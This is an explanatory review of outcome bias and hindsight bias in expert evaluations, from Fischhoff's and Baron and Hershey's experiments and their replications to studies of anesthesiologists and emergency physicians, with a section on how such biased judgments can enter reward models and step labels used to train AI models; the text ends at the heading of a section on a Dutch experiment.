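# Outcome and hindsight bias in expert critiques of past decisions

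## What outcome bias and hindsight bias are, and how critiques become training data

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are errors people make when they review a past decision whose outcome they already know. Both concepts come from laboratory experiments. Fischhoff's 1975 experiments introduced hindsight bias, and *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) introduced outcome bias. Both biases matter wherever experts grade other experts' work, as in hospital case reviews and malpractice suits. Such reviews now also supply data for training and testing AI models.

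In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used two versions of a case in an experiment with doctors who supervise residents, who are doctors still in training. In both versions, a patient comes to a general practice short of breath, and the resident assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering or testing for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can also cause breathlessness and can be fatal. The versions are identical until the last paragraph, where the patient recovers in one and deteriorates from an undiagnosed clot in the other.

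The *ex ante quality* of a decision is how good it was given what the decision-maker could know at the time. Negligence law in many countries applies roughly this standard. The resident's decision has the same ex ante quality whether the patient recovers or deteriorates, and that quality is not especially high, since the resident never looked into a dangerous diagnosis that fitted the symptoms. A supervisor should therefore give the decision the same mark in both versions.

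*Outcome bias* is judging a decision by its result more than the result's value as evidence justifies. A supervisor who would fail the resident after the deterioration but pass the same resident after the recovery shows this bias, and the lenient mark may be as much a product of it as the harsh one. Results are sometimes evidence about a decision. A reviewer who doesn't know what the doctor saw can fairly take a bad ending as a hint that the doctor overlooked something. In the pneumonia case, the reviewer has the same clinical information as the resident, so the ending adds little. Audit researchers usually speak of an *outcome effect*, the measured difference in ratings of the same decision when only the reported result differs. That term leaves open how much of the difference is a mistake.

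*Hindsight bias* is overestimating, after learning a result, how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. A supervisor who is told about the clot looks back at the breathlessness and decides that a clot was a strong possibility from the start. If told about the recovery instead, the same supervisor might find pneumonia the obvious reading. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three levels: misremembering one's own earlier prediction, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. Someone who reviews a stranger's case has usually made no earlier prediction to misremember, so the second and third levels matter most for critiques.

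Roese and Vohs also explain how hindsight bias differs from ordinary learning. If a new X-ray shows a tumour, today's physician should use it to plan treatment. But it is an error to use the new X-ray to decide what an earlier physician should have seen in an older film that looks normal to the unaided eye.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias often occur together. Baron and Hershey described two ways a bad result can lower a reviewer's verdict on a decision. It can raise the reviewer's estimate of how probable the result was, which lowers the verdict. It can also lower the verdict directly, even when the reviewer knows and accepts the true probability. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, illustrate the difference between the biases with a risky operation that ends in death. Hindsight bias would make the death seem more foreseeable than it was, and outcome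 bias would lower the reviewer's opinion of the surgeon's decision or competence. Blank and colleagues add that a reviewer might mark the surgeon down from a wish to restore justice, without considering probability at all.

Either bias can therefore occur without the other. A supervisor who has read about the clot may greatly overestimate how likely it was at the first visit, which is hindsight bias, but still not blame the resident, because a beginner working alone with a full waiting room could hardly be expected to catch it. Another supervisor may correctly judge that a clot was improbable in this patient but condemn the decision anyway because the patient came to harm, which is outcome bias. Correcting the first supervisor's estimate would not change the verdict on the resident.

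The word "decision" is ambiguous. Blank and colleagues point out that people naturally call ordering the fish a good decision when the fish was delicious. They mean the whole event, including how it turned out. A reviewer asked only "was this a good decision?" may judge either the event or the reasoning that led to it. Two reviewers can therefore give opposite labels without disagreeing about anything the doctor did.

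### From a verdict to a training signal

A language model is a program that generates text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers to make outputs that score well on some measure more likely. For a sum, the measure can be an automatic check of the answer. Nobody can write down a formula for good medical advice, but an experienced doctor can often recognise it on sight. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes the central role of human feedback in AI development to this observation.

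The simplest form of expert feedback is a score, such as 5 out of 10. Given enough scored answers, developers can train a *reward model*, which learns from human or machine judgments to score outputs that no expert has read. Its scores then guide the training of another model. Because two doctors may give the same answer different scores, developers often ask for a pairwise comparison instead, in which the expert sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. The model in training then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters towards answers that score well. This can continue for a long time without expert review, so any consistent quirk in the experts' choices can carry over to answers they never saw.

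A pairwise comparison also records only that an expert preferred answer A to answer B, not why. The label is the same whether the expert preferred A for its reasoning or because the patient in A's story got better.

A *critique*, a reviewer's written account of what was right and wrong in a decision or an answer, does include reasons. Some newer reward models work in this medium. A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers and then names the one it prefers, and developers commonly train it by rewarding agreement with the human choice. With only two options, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue, the model can reach the right choice on the back of a poor critique, and training then reinforces the poor critique as well. Their remedy draws on critiques that people wrote. A language model turns each human critique into a checklist of key points, and a part of the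 system called the rubric generator learns from these to write checklists for new cases. A separate verifier then marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated in the machine's critique. With *m* points covered, *u* missing and *e* misstated, the quality of the critique is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A misstated point adds twice as much to the denominator as a missing one. A critique that covers two points, misses one and misstates one scores 4/7, or about 0.57. A critique gets this credit only when the model also picks the right answer.

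A reviewer's emphasis could affect how machine critiques are scored. Suppose a supervisor who knows about the clot devotes most of a critique to the missing test. "Notes the failure to test for a clot" becomes a key point, and machine critiques earn credit for including it. That would be fair in the pneumonia case, since omitting the test was a real mistake. It would be less fair if omitting the test had been reasonable and the supervisor had raised it only because of the outcome.

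Human critiques are expensive, so a small number of them has to serve a much larger dataset. In *EnGRICH*, 12,000 of the 60,000 training comparisons come with a human critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which rewards a model for writing critiques similar to human ones, lists the difficulty and cost of collecting human critiques as a limitation.

Experts can also write *error annotations*, which are labels that record whether, where or how a decision or reasoning step went wrong. The best-known collection comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), built at OpenAI from model-written solutions to mathematics problems, with about 800,000 labels on single steps. In one problem, the task is to find the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. The solution uses *x*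 for the numerator and 3*x* − 7 for the denominator, and reaches 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 by its fifth line. A human labeler marks each line positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that is valid but unhelpful. If the fifth line had been 5*x* = 6*x* − 7, the labeler would have marked it negative, and the training labels would have stopped there. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses the position of the first wrong step, because after a mistake it is unclear what a "correct" next step would be.

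Developers use step labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. The version that Lightman and colleagues built estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.20 give about 0.16, so a single doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score. An outcome reward model learns only from final results, so it rewards a wrong argument that reaches the right answer, much as a recovery can hide the resident's omission.

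*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that because human labels for each step are expensive, developers of process reward models often define a step's value as the chance of reaching the correct final answer from it. A model continues the solution many times from that step, and if six of eight continuations reach the known answer, the step gets 0.75. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that this estimate still depends on the final target. This differs from outcome bias as defined above, because the estimate averages over many possible endings, while a biased reviewer grades by the one that happened. But it still measures how often a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is sound, so a careless step that later steps usually repair will score high.

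*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) notes that the distinction between feedback on results and feedback on steps applies to any sequence of actions, not only to mathematics. A supervisor can judge the sequence by its outcome or judge each action separately. But judging each action separately may not prevent outcome bias, because the supervisor may already know the outcome.

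That judge can also be an *AI judge*, a language model used to grade the work of a model or a person. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns systems that search for documents before they answer, a language model writes the step labels and the research team checks a sample of 50 by hand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's expectation that people will need AI's help to supervise sufficiently powerful systems. An AI judge's prompt may include the result of the work it is grading.

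### How the result reaches the reviewer

In medicine, reviewers usually work from a case file compiled after the event, which includes later findings such as a scan or an autopsy. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* notes that when reviewers decide whether a diagnostic error occurred, more information about the correct diagnosis is available. Some reviewers assume that what was discovered later was already apparent at the time of the decision. Hugh and Dekker, in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, cite a claimant's expert who assumed that a neurological deficit must have been observable when the defendant examined the patient, although the clinical records did not support this. Henriksen and Kaplan, in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, warn that investigations that work backwards from the result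 may also fail to capture why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

In AI training data, the equivalent is often a reference answer, the solution that the makers of a dataset hold to be correct. The labeling screen in *Let's Verify Step by Step* displays it next to the problem. This probably does little harm in algebra and may well help, because whether 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 follows from the line before doesn't depend on the answer. Printing "pulmonary embolism" at the top of a clinical case is more likely to do harm, because the soundness of a step depends on what the doctor knew when taking it, and the doctor didn't yet know the diagnosis.

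When an AI agent carries out a long task such as repairing a program, a failed test may reveal the outcome to the reviewer. The reviewer opens the *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's steps, sees at the end that the software did not pass, and then looks back through the steps for the mistake. Developers can keep some of this information out of a prompt. When the reward model in *EnGRICH* revises a failed assessment, Li and colleagues show it the checklist but not the correct choice or whether its own choice was right, so that it cannot simply switch its choice.

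Even with the outcome removed from the file, reviewers can tell that somebody chose the case for review. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Hospitals are probably similar. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) write that cases with poor outcomes are likely to be investigated more, even when the care was no different. Reviewers know that cases are selected this way. A radiologist quoted by Hugh and Dekker says that when films come from a lawyer, the only question is "what was missed on these films?" Hugh and Dekker argue that recreating the original conditions would require slipping the films unannounced into a stack of routine work. Training data can be selected in a similar way. Lightman and colleagues deliberately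 sent their labelers convincing solutions with wrong final answers, because these were the most informative to label. A labeler who has worked through enough of them has reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

How much does knowing the outcome change an expert's judgment of the same decision? And when developers use such judgments to train or test an AI model, how much does the model come to favour decisions that turned out well over decisions that were good at the time?

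## The founding laboratory experiments and when an outcome is fair evidence

In the first experiments on outcome knowledge, the subjects were students rather than experts, and they judged how likely an event had been, not whether anyone had decided well. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students at two Israeli universities a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event and four ways it might have ended. One account described the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but fought on ground that suited them, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The four possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. The other accounts covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and the cases of two people in therapy.

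Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the account. The other four also read a final sentence that stated one of the endings as fact, so three of those four groups read something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending based on the passage. Students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% among students who read no ending and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

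Fischhoff ran this design six times, and in all 24 comparisons, reporting an ending raised the probability that participants gave it. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, with a range of 3.6 to 23.4. Relative to the starting probability, the increase was largest for unlikely endings.

Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism", the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. The qualifier "relatively" is needed because only about 2% of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. The ending also changed which facts students thought were important. On a seven-point scale of relevance, the officers' hard-won caution scored 5.8 among students who believed the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. This effect may matter more for critiques than the effect on probabilities, since much of writing a critique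 is picking out the facts that counted.

Raising a probability in hindsight can be reasonable. Fischhoff pointed out that someone who had seen four identical campaigns, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should raise their estimate of a Gurkha win after seeing another one. He therefore ran two further experiments with questions that had a right answer. In one, 80 students who knew an ending had to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points above those of students who didn't know it. In the other, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not learned the ending. Guessers who knew an ending gave it a probability 8.7 points higher than guessers who didn't. A case reviewer does something similar when judging what a colleague could have expected.

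Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment on ignoring a known ending with 890 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.60. (Cohen's *d* is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect.) Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered replication of Fischhoff's study, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. Rubin, writing about preregistration, quotes a 2026 paper in which Blank and other hindsight researchers concluded that the field had overestimated how general the bias is.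 They had looked for it in judgments of research findings and didn't find the pattern they expected. The bias has turned up in many other settings, but a reviewer who learns an ending won't necessarily shift their estimate by ten points.

### Five studies of decisions

Baron and Hershey tested whether a decision's result changes how people judge it, even when the result can't change the probabilities. They therefore told participants the odds the decision-maker had faced. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

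The decision looks reasonable on these figures. Without the operation, the man can expect to live ten more years, in pain. With it, he has a 92% chance of living about fifteen more, which averages to 13.8 years. Although these figures are the same in both versions, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), the decision's average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

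| Study | Participants | Decisions | Measure | Effect of a good result rather than a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical | Quality, −3 to 3 | 0.70 higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical | Quality, −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 higher, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Money gambles | Quality, −30 to 30 | 9.9 higher |
| 4 | 29 | Medical | Quality, −30 to 30; future competence, 0 to 100 | 2.9 higher; 3.4 higher |
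| 5 | 111 | Card gambles | Willingness to let the person choose again | After wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 more and 20 less |

The effects in the medical studies are modest. A gap of 2.9 is about a twentieth of a 60-point scale, and in the first study nearly half of the matched pairs got identical ratings. The design probably made the effects look smaller. In the first four studies each person rated both versions of a case, and many in the first study said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

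The gambling study left little room to guess what the decision-maker knew. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and participants could assume that a fair roulette wheel settled the result. Their ratings of his decision to gamble averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he took the safe $200. That decision averaged 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

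In the card study, another student chose between an ordinary deck, half red and half black, and a "mystery" deck of unknown make-up. A red card paid $20 to both the student and the participant. Each participant saw only one result, and the student who lost sometimes reasoned better than the one who won. Switching to the ordinary deck after drawing a red card from the mystery deck was a slightly poor move, because one red card is a reason to think that the mystery deck holds many. Switching after a black card was sensible. Participants nonetheless became more willing to let the student choose for them after a win and less willing after a loss, though about half didn't change their minds.

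Most participants did not believe that outcomes should count. In the first study, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should affect the rating. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, yet all four had given successes higher average ratings. For the fourth study, Baron and Hershey dropped the ratings of people who thought outcomes were relevant to those ratings, and the effect remained. One of those people wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", apparently treating luck as a skill.

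### The replications

The first study's influential result rests on only twenty people. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of that study with 692 people from an online labour market, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. They used only the heart operation case. Each person read one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the choice and the operation either succeeded or failed.

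Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of *d* = 1.10. Ratings of the patient's decision averaged 1.76 and 0.90, or *d* = 0.77. For the same cases in 1988, Aiyer and colleagues calculate *d* = 0.53 and 0.21. The two sets of effects aren't directly comparable, because the 1988 participants rated both versions and could aim for consistency. The new design is closer to real reviewing, where a reviewer sees only one outcome per case.

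Some features of the replication may have enlarged the effect. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, which drew attention to the result. Aiyer and colleagues also tested only one scenario, which may produce an unusually strong effect. Neither they nor Baron and Hershey included a group that read no outcome, so their data can't show how much of the gap comes from credit for success and how much from blame for failure. Ratings of the physician were almost twice as spread out after a failure as after a success, which suggests that the death had little effect on some participants' ratings and a large effect on others'.

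Participants in the replication differed from those in the original study on whether outcomes *should* count. Only 44 said outcomes probably or definitely should not, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Those 44 still rated successes higher (*d* = 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1). The change of design may explain part of the difference between the studies. People who have just rated two cases that differ only in their endings can see the point of the question, while people who have read one case may take it as asking whether results matter. Either way, it is no longer safe to assume that people who mark down an unlucky decision are breaking a rule they accept, because many of them may never have accepted that outcomes should not count.

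A related finding has not held up. In 2010 Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported that chance results changed how ethical a decision looked to observers, especially when the victim was identified. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of the studies, and its main preregistered analysis did not confirm the result. Bazerman, who worked on both papers, wrote in February 2025 that he had lost faith in the 2010 paper's claims. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors' page *Nameless Plus Harmless = Blameless*, which also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five of the 2010 studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data.

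The two replications tested different judgments, one of whether a decision was correct and the other of whether it was ethical, so this failure doesn't overturn the successful replication by Aiyer and colleagues. But it removes one reason to think that outcome bias affects every kind of judgment equally. None of the raters so far were practising doctors, though other researchers have run similar experiments on doctors.

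### When a result is evidence about a decision

The main objection to all this research is that results are often evidence about the quality of decisions. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review essay, argues that courts have worried so much about hindsight bias that they neglect this. It proposes treating outcome information as its own category of evidence, with a framework for how much weight to give it and when a jury should hear it. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be evidence about decisions.

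Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far a result should move a reviewer:

$$\frac{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{bad result})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{bad result})}=\frac{P(\text{poor})}{P(\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(\text{bad result}\mid\text{poor})}{P(\text{bad result}\mid\text{sound})}$$

The left side is the odds that the decision was poor once the reviewer knows it turned out badly. The right side is the odds before the reviewer knew this, multiplied by how many times as often poor decisions turn out badly as sound ones do.

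Suppose a reviewer has only a thin summary of a case and can't tell what the doctor saw or asked. From experience, the reviewer thinks that 80% of such decisions are sound, and that patients come to harm after 10% of sound decisions and 30% of poor ones. In 100 such cases, harm would follow 8 of the 80 sound decisions and 6 of the 20 poor ones. If the reviewer learns that the patient was harmed, the chance that the decision was sound therefore falls from 80% to 57%. If the patient does well, it rises only to 84%, because most patients do well even after poor decisions. Two rational reviewers who read different endings would therefore differ by 27 points. An experiment that gave its raters such a summary and found that gap would have found an outcome effect, but not outcome bias. A reviewer who read of harm and put the chance at, say, 30% would show bias, because the harm justifies a fall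 only to 57%.

An outcome can also be fair evidence of skill. Suppose half of the surgeons who perform an operation lose 4% of their patients and the other half lose 12%. A reviewer who can't tell which group a surgeon belongs to should start at even odds. The chance that the surgeon is in the weaker group is 75% after one death and 48% after one survival. After a death, the reviewer could therefore fairly think less of the surgeon's technique, but not of the decision to operate, unless the surgeon should have known about the higher death rate and sent the patient elsewhere.

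In the heart operation case, a reviewer who has all of the physician's information may still be unsure whether five more years of life and relief from pain are worth an 8% risk of death. But the risk is 8% whether or not the operation was a good choice, so the last fraction in the formula is 8% over 8%, or 1, and the death doesn't change the odds. A reviewer who was 80% sure that the operation was a good choice should still be 80% sure after learning that the patient died.

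An intermediate case is the reviewer who has all the facts but is unsure how to interpret them. Suppose a supervisor thinks it equally plausible that a patient's symptoms meant a 5% or a 20% chance of a blood clot, which gives an overall estimate of 12.5%. If a clot turns up, the higher figure becomes four times as plausible as the lower one, and the estimate rises to 17%. This shift is rational, and if a competent doctor ought to have known the right figure, it can fairly make the verdict a little harsher. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, makes a related distinction between using an outcome to revise one's own estimate and using it to judge somebody else's. The revised estimate can then help show what the other person should have thought.

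Some writers go further and defend hindsight bias itself. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a forum post, argues that people who are unsure what they used to think should let the outcome influence their guess about it. In *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, Gerken (2024) responds to a philosophical argument of this kind. Gerken argues that psychologists have often recognised the point and designed their studies to account for it, and that ample evidence for both biases remains.

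An example from Fischhoff and Beyth helps to show the limits of the defence. An urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Someone draws two red and two blue, putting each ball back, and then draws a blue. Before the fifth draw, the chance of blue was 50%. Afterwards, the chance of blue on the next draw should be judged higher, and if every proportion was equally plausible at the start, it is 4/7, or 57%. The observer has learned something about the urn, but a person who bet before the fifth draw on the basis of a 50% chance was still right to do so.

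An older study of nurses, which Baron and Hershey discuss, did not rule out the possibility that the outcome was fair evidence. Nurses read about a colleague who had left a bed rail down, and they judged the colleague more harshly if the patient fell. The fall might have been a sign that the patient was restless, which the colleague could have seen.

The gambling and card studies come closest to giving the rater all the information the decision maker had. The odds were either explicit or equally unknown to both, and carrying out the choice took no skill. Among the medical studies, the fourth has the tightest controls. Participants read that the physician had no more relevant information than they did, that other hospital staff carried out the procedure, and that the physician had no say in who those staff were. Baron and Hershey added the point about staff because pilot participants had cited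 surgical skill as a reason to count the outcome. The outcome still had a small effect on ratings, which is hard to explain as fair inference.

The replication by Aiyer and colleagues is less strict. Their scenario gives the 8% risk but leaves open whether the physician knew anything else or performed the operation. Some of the drop in the physician's ratings could therefore reflect reasonable suspicion. The patient's ratings are better evidence, because a patient doesn't perform his own surgery, and they also fell, by 0.86 points on the seven-point scale. The physician's ratings fell further, but not necessarily because of suspicion. Some participants objected that the physician should have left the choice to the patient, and this objection was more common when the operation failed.

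Participants may also have disbelieved what they read. Baron and Hershey concede this but reply that disbelief without a good reason is still a source of biased judgment. Separately, *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) criticised studies that report an effect of outcomes without showing that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995) replied that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes whether or not it is a mistake. Both positions are useful for reading experiments on experts, whose interpretation depends heavily on what the reviewer could see. A physician who reviews a chart never saw the patient, while someone who annotates an AI agent's work from a complete trajectory may have nearly all the information the agent had.

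### Why known outcomes change judgments

Baron and Hershey's main explanation for outcome bias is that people overuse a good rule. A bad result is usually a sign of a bad decision when little else is known, but people keep applying this rule even after they have learned enough to judge the decision without it. Some participants defended their ratings this way. The explanation is plausible and fits the Bayesian account well, but none of the five studies tested it directly.

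They did test a second idea, that a result draws attention to the arguments on its side. After a patient dies in surgery, for example, the risk of death would seem more important, even to someone trying to judge the decision afresh. Participants rated the importance of various considerations, and after good outcomes they gave more weight to those in favour of the decision. But this held only for physicians' decisions about surgery and, in the gambling study, for results that people actually received. It didn't hold for patients' decisions, diagnostic tests or forgone winnings, although outcome bias appeared in all of these, so attention is at most part of the cause. The only evidence for the explanation that people believe luck is a personal trait comes from participants' remarks.

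Aiyer and colleagues examined three other possible explanations for the outcome bias. People who read about a success were more likely to think that most others would have chosen the operation too, and this accounted for roughly 15% of the variance in the bias. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. Neither the belief that outcomes should count nor the amount of responsibility people assigned explained the effect. Unexpectedly, participants held decision-makers more responsible for successes than for failures.

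Fischhoff favoured the explanation that hindsight bias comes from how people make sense of a story. When they learn how an event ended, they combine the ending with everything else they know about it, which changes what the earlier facts mean to them. This feels so natural that they don't notice it, which would explain why students could not answer as if they had never read the ending. The changed relevance ratings fit this account but don't rule out Fischhoff's alternatives. People may reason backwards from the ending, as one might solve a maze from the exit and never meet the wrong turnings. Or they may start by giving what happened a probability of 100% and then lower it too little.

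More recent work treats hindsight bias as a by-product of ordinary learning. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) follows up a 2023 finding by Groß and colleagues. In that research, people estimated quantities and later tried to recall their estimates. Their memories drifted towards the true values even when the values they had learned were for *other* items in the same domain, and the drift went along with better estimates for new items. This evidence concerns memory for one's own answers, so it applies less directly to a reviewer who never made a prediction about the case. If the same process affects reviewers, the information that teaches them about a disease also makes it harder for them to judge a colleague who lacked that information.

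## Randomised experiments with anesthesiologists and other physicians

Doctors have reasons to do better than students at separating a decision from its result, since they know the treatments and most have seen good care end badly. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested whether this knowledge and experience are enough, with 112 practising anesthesiologists as reviewers.

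Cheney helped lead a project, begun in 1985, that studied closed malpractice claims to learn what goes wrong in anesthesia. Independent reviewers judged how far poor care had contributed to each injury, and the team wanted to know whether those reviewers were biased, according to an account in Cooper, *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, of a talk by Cheney.

Caplan and colleagues took 21 of the project's cases, in which patients had suffered either temporary or permanent injuries. For each case they wrote a second version that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They randomly divided the versions into two sets so that each reviewer read only one version of any case, and they didn't tell the reviewers what the study was about. The reviewers used their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice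 to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

In 15 of the 21 cases (71%), reviewers approved of the care significantly less often when the injury was permanent. At the conventional significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in 21. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. Because the effect appeared in both directions, odd-looking invented endings can't explain it, and neither can worse care in the cases that really ended in permanent injury.

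Percentage points are easy to misread as per cent. If 70% of ratings approved of the care after a temporary injury, a fall of 31 points would leave 39%, and the share that didn't approve would roughly double, from 30% to 61%. According to a summary of Caplan and colleagues on a US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality website, reviewers were "approximately 30% more likely" to call the care substandard after a severe injury. Taken literally, that would raise the share that didn't approve from 30% to only 39%.

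The third answer, "impossible to judge", also hides some of the effect. Hugh and Dekker point out that a severe injury made the anesthesiologists both harsher and more willing to give a verdict at all. If fewer ratings were "impossible to judge" after a permanent injury, the share of "less than appropriate" ratings must have risen by more than the share of "appropriate" ratings fell.

Some of this could be fair inference rather than bias, and the study can't separate the two. The reviewers worked from a summary and didn't see how quickly the anesthesiologist reacted, so a lasting injury might reasonably suggest a slow reaction. Both outcomes were also bad, so the study measures the effect of severity but not how the same reviewers would have rated the care if the patient had been unharmed.

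Cheney also reported in the talk that when pairs of reviewers independently read the same claim files, they agreed only slightly about the care if the injury was temporary. For permanent injuries the agreement was fair to good, but Cheney thought this could simply reflect the greater tendency to condemn care that ended in permanent injury. Some of the agreement may have arisen because both reviewers knew how badly the patient had fared, although people who run reviews usually take agreement as a sign that the verdicts are sound.

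### Emergency physicians who read no ending

For *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, Gupta, Schriger and Tabas (2011) wrote six emergency cases, with care ranging from poor to excellent, and put them in a web survey that 587 emergency physicians completed. Some of the physicians, chosen at random, read no outcomes, a comparison group that the earlier experiments lacked. The rest read a mixture of good and bad outcomes. Everyone rated the care in five grades (poor, below average, average, good, outstanding) and on a scale from 0 to 100.

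In all six cases, ratings were highest after a good outcome and lowest after a bad one. The outcome shifted ratings by about one grade, for example from good to average, when the care was of intermediate quality, and by less when it was clearly good or clearly bad. Hospitals and courts most need an expert opinion in the intermediate cases, where the outcome influences that opinion most. Van Sassen and colleagues wrote all their cases to be ambiguous, and their 62 supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a recovery and 5.25 after harm, on either side of the Dutch pass mark of 6.

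A fair reviewer would also change their judgment most when unsure, so this pattern doesn't prove bias. If harm is three times as common after poor decisions as after sound ones, and reviewers know this, a reviewer who starts out 50% sure that a decision was sound should drop to 25% on learning that the patient came to harm. One who starts at 95% should drop only to 86%, and one who starts at 5% should drop to about 2%.

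Another finding is harder to explain as fair inference. Compared with the "no outcome" ratings, good outcomes raised ratings more than bad outcomes lowered them. For a fair reviewer, the possible rises and falls in the verdict, weighted by the probability of each result, must cancel out. Otherwise the reviewer could predict which way the verdict would move before hearing the result, and should already have moved it. The rarer result should therefore move the verdict further. In the earlier example of a reviewer with a thin case summary, harm was the rarer result and moved the verdict much further than a good result did.

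The emergency physicians did the reverse, which would be fair only if they expected most of these patients to come to harm. That seems unlikely, because Dutch physicians who later read four of the same cases without an ending put the average chance of a bad outcome between 7% and 49%. This argument isn't conclusive, since a quality rating is not a probability. A more ordinary explanation is that physicians who are asked to grade a colleague's care without being told the result may suspect that it was bad. Their ratings would then already be close to those of physicians who read a bad ending.

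In *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the St Emlyn's blog, Simon Carley describes a smaller British experiment by Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019). They invited 93 clinicians to score the care in three cases from 1 to 5, as if for a hospital meeting on quality. In each case the patient went home and, depending on the version, either recovered fully or died shortly afterwards.

Clinicians rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day. This difference of two grades on a five-point scale is about twice the shift in the American middling cases. They rated the care of a patient with a headache as adequate after a recovery and poor after a death. For the remaining patient, who had chest pain, the outcome made no clear difference. These shifts in ratings of care are outcome bias, although Banham-Hall and Stevens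 called the effect hindsight bias.

Carley lists several weaknesses. All the participants apparently came from one institution, it isn't clear how the team recruited them, and everyone read the cases in the same order. Carley also noticed that the clinicians disagreed widely, with every case receiving the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent. The outcome changed the typical score a lot, but any single score could depend at least as much on which clinician gave it.

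British doctors have a legal duty to be open with families about errors. Banham-Hall and Stevens predicted that if reviewers see error wherever a patient has died, families will hear that a mistake killed their relative when it didn't. They also predicted that nobody will learn from the mistakes made in cases where the patient survived, if reviewers see good care in all of them. Both consequences are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

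### The Dutch experiment

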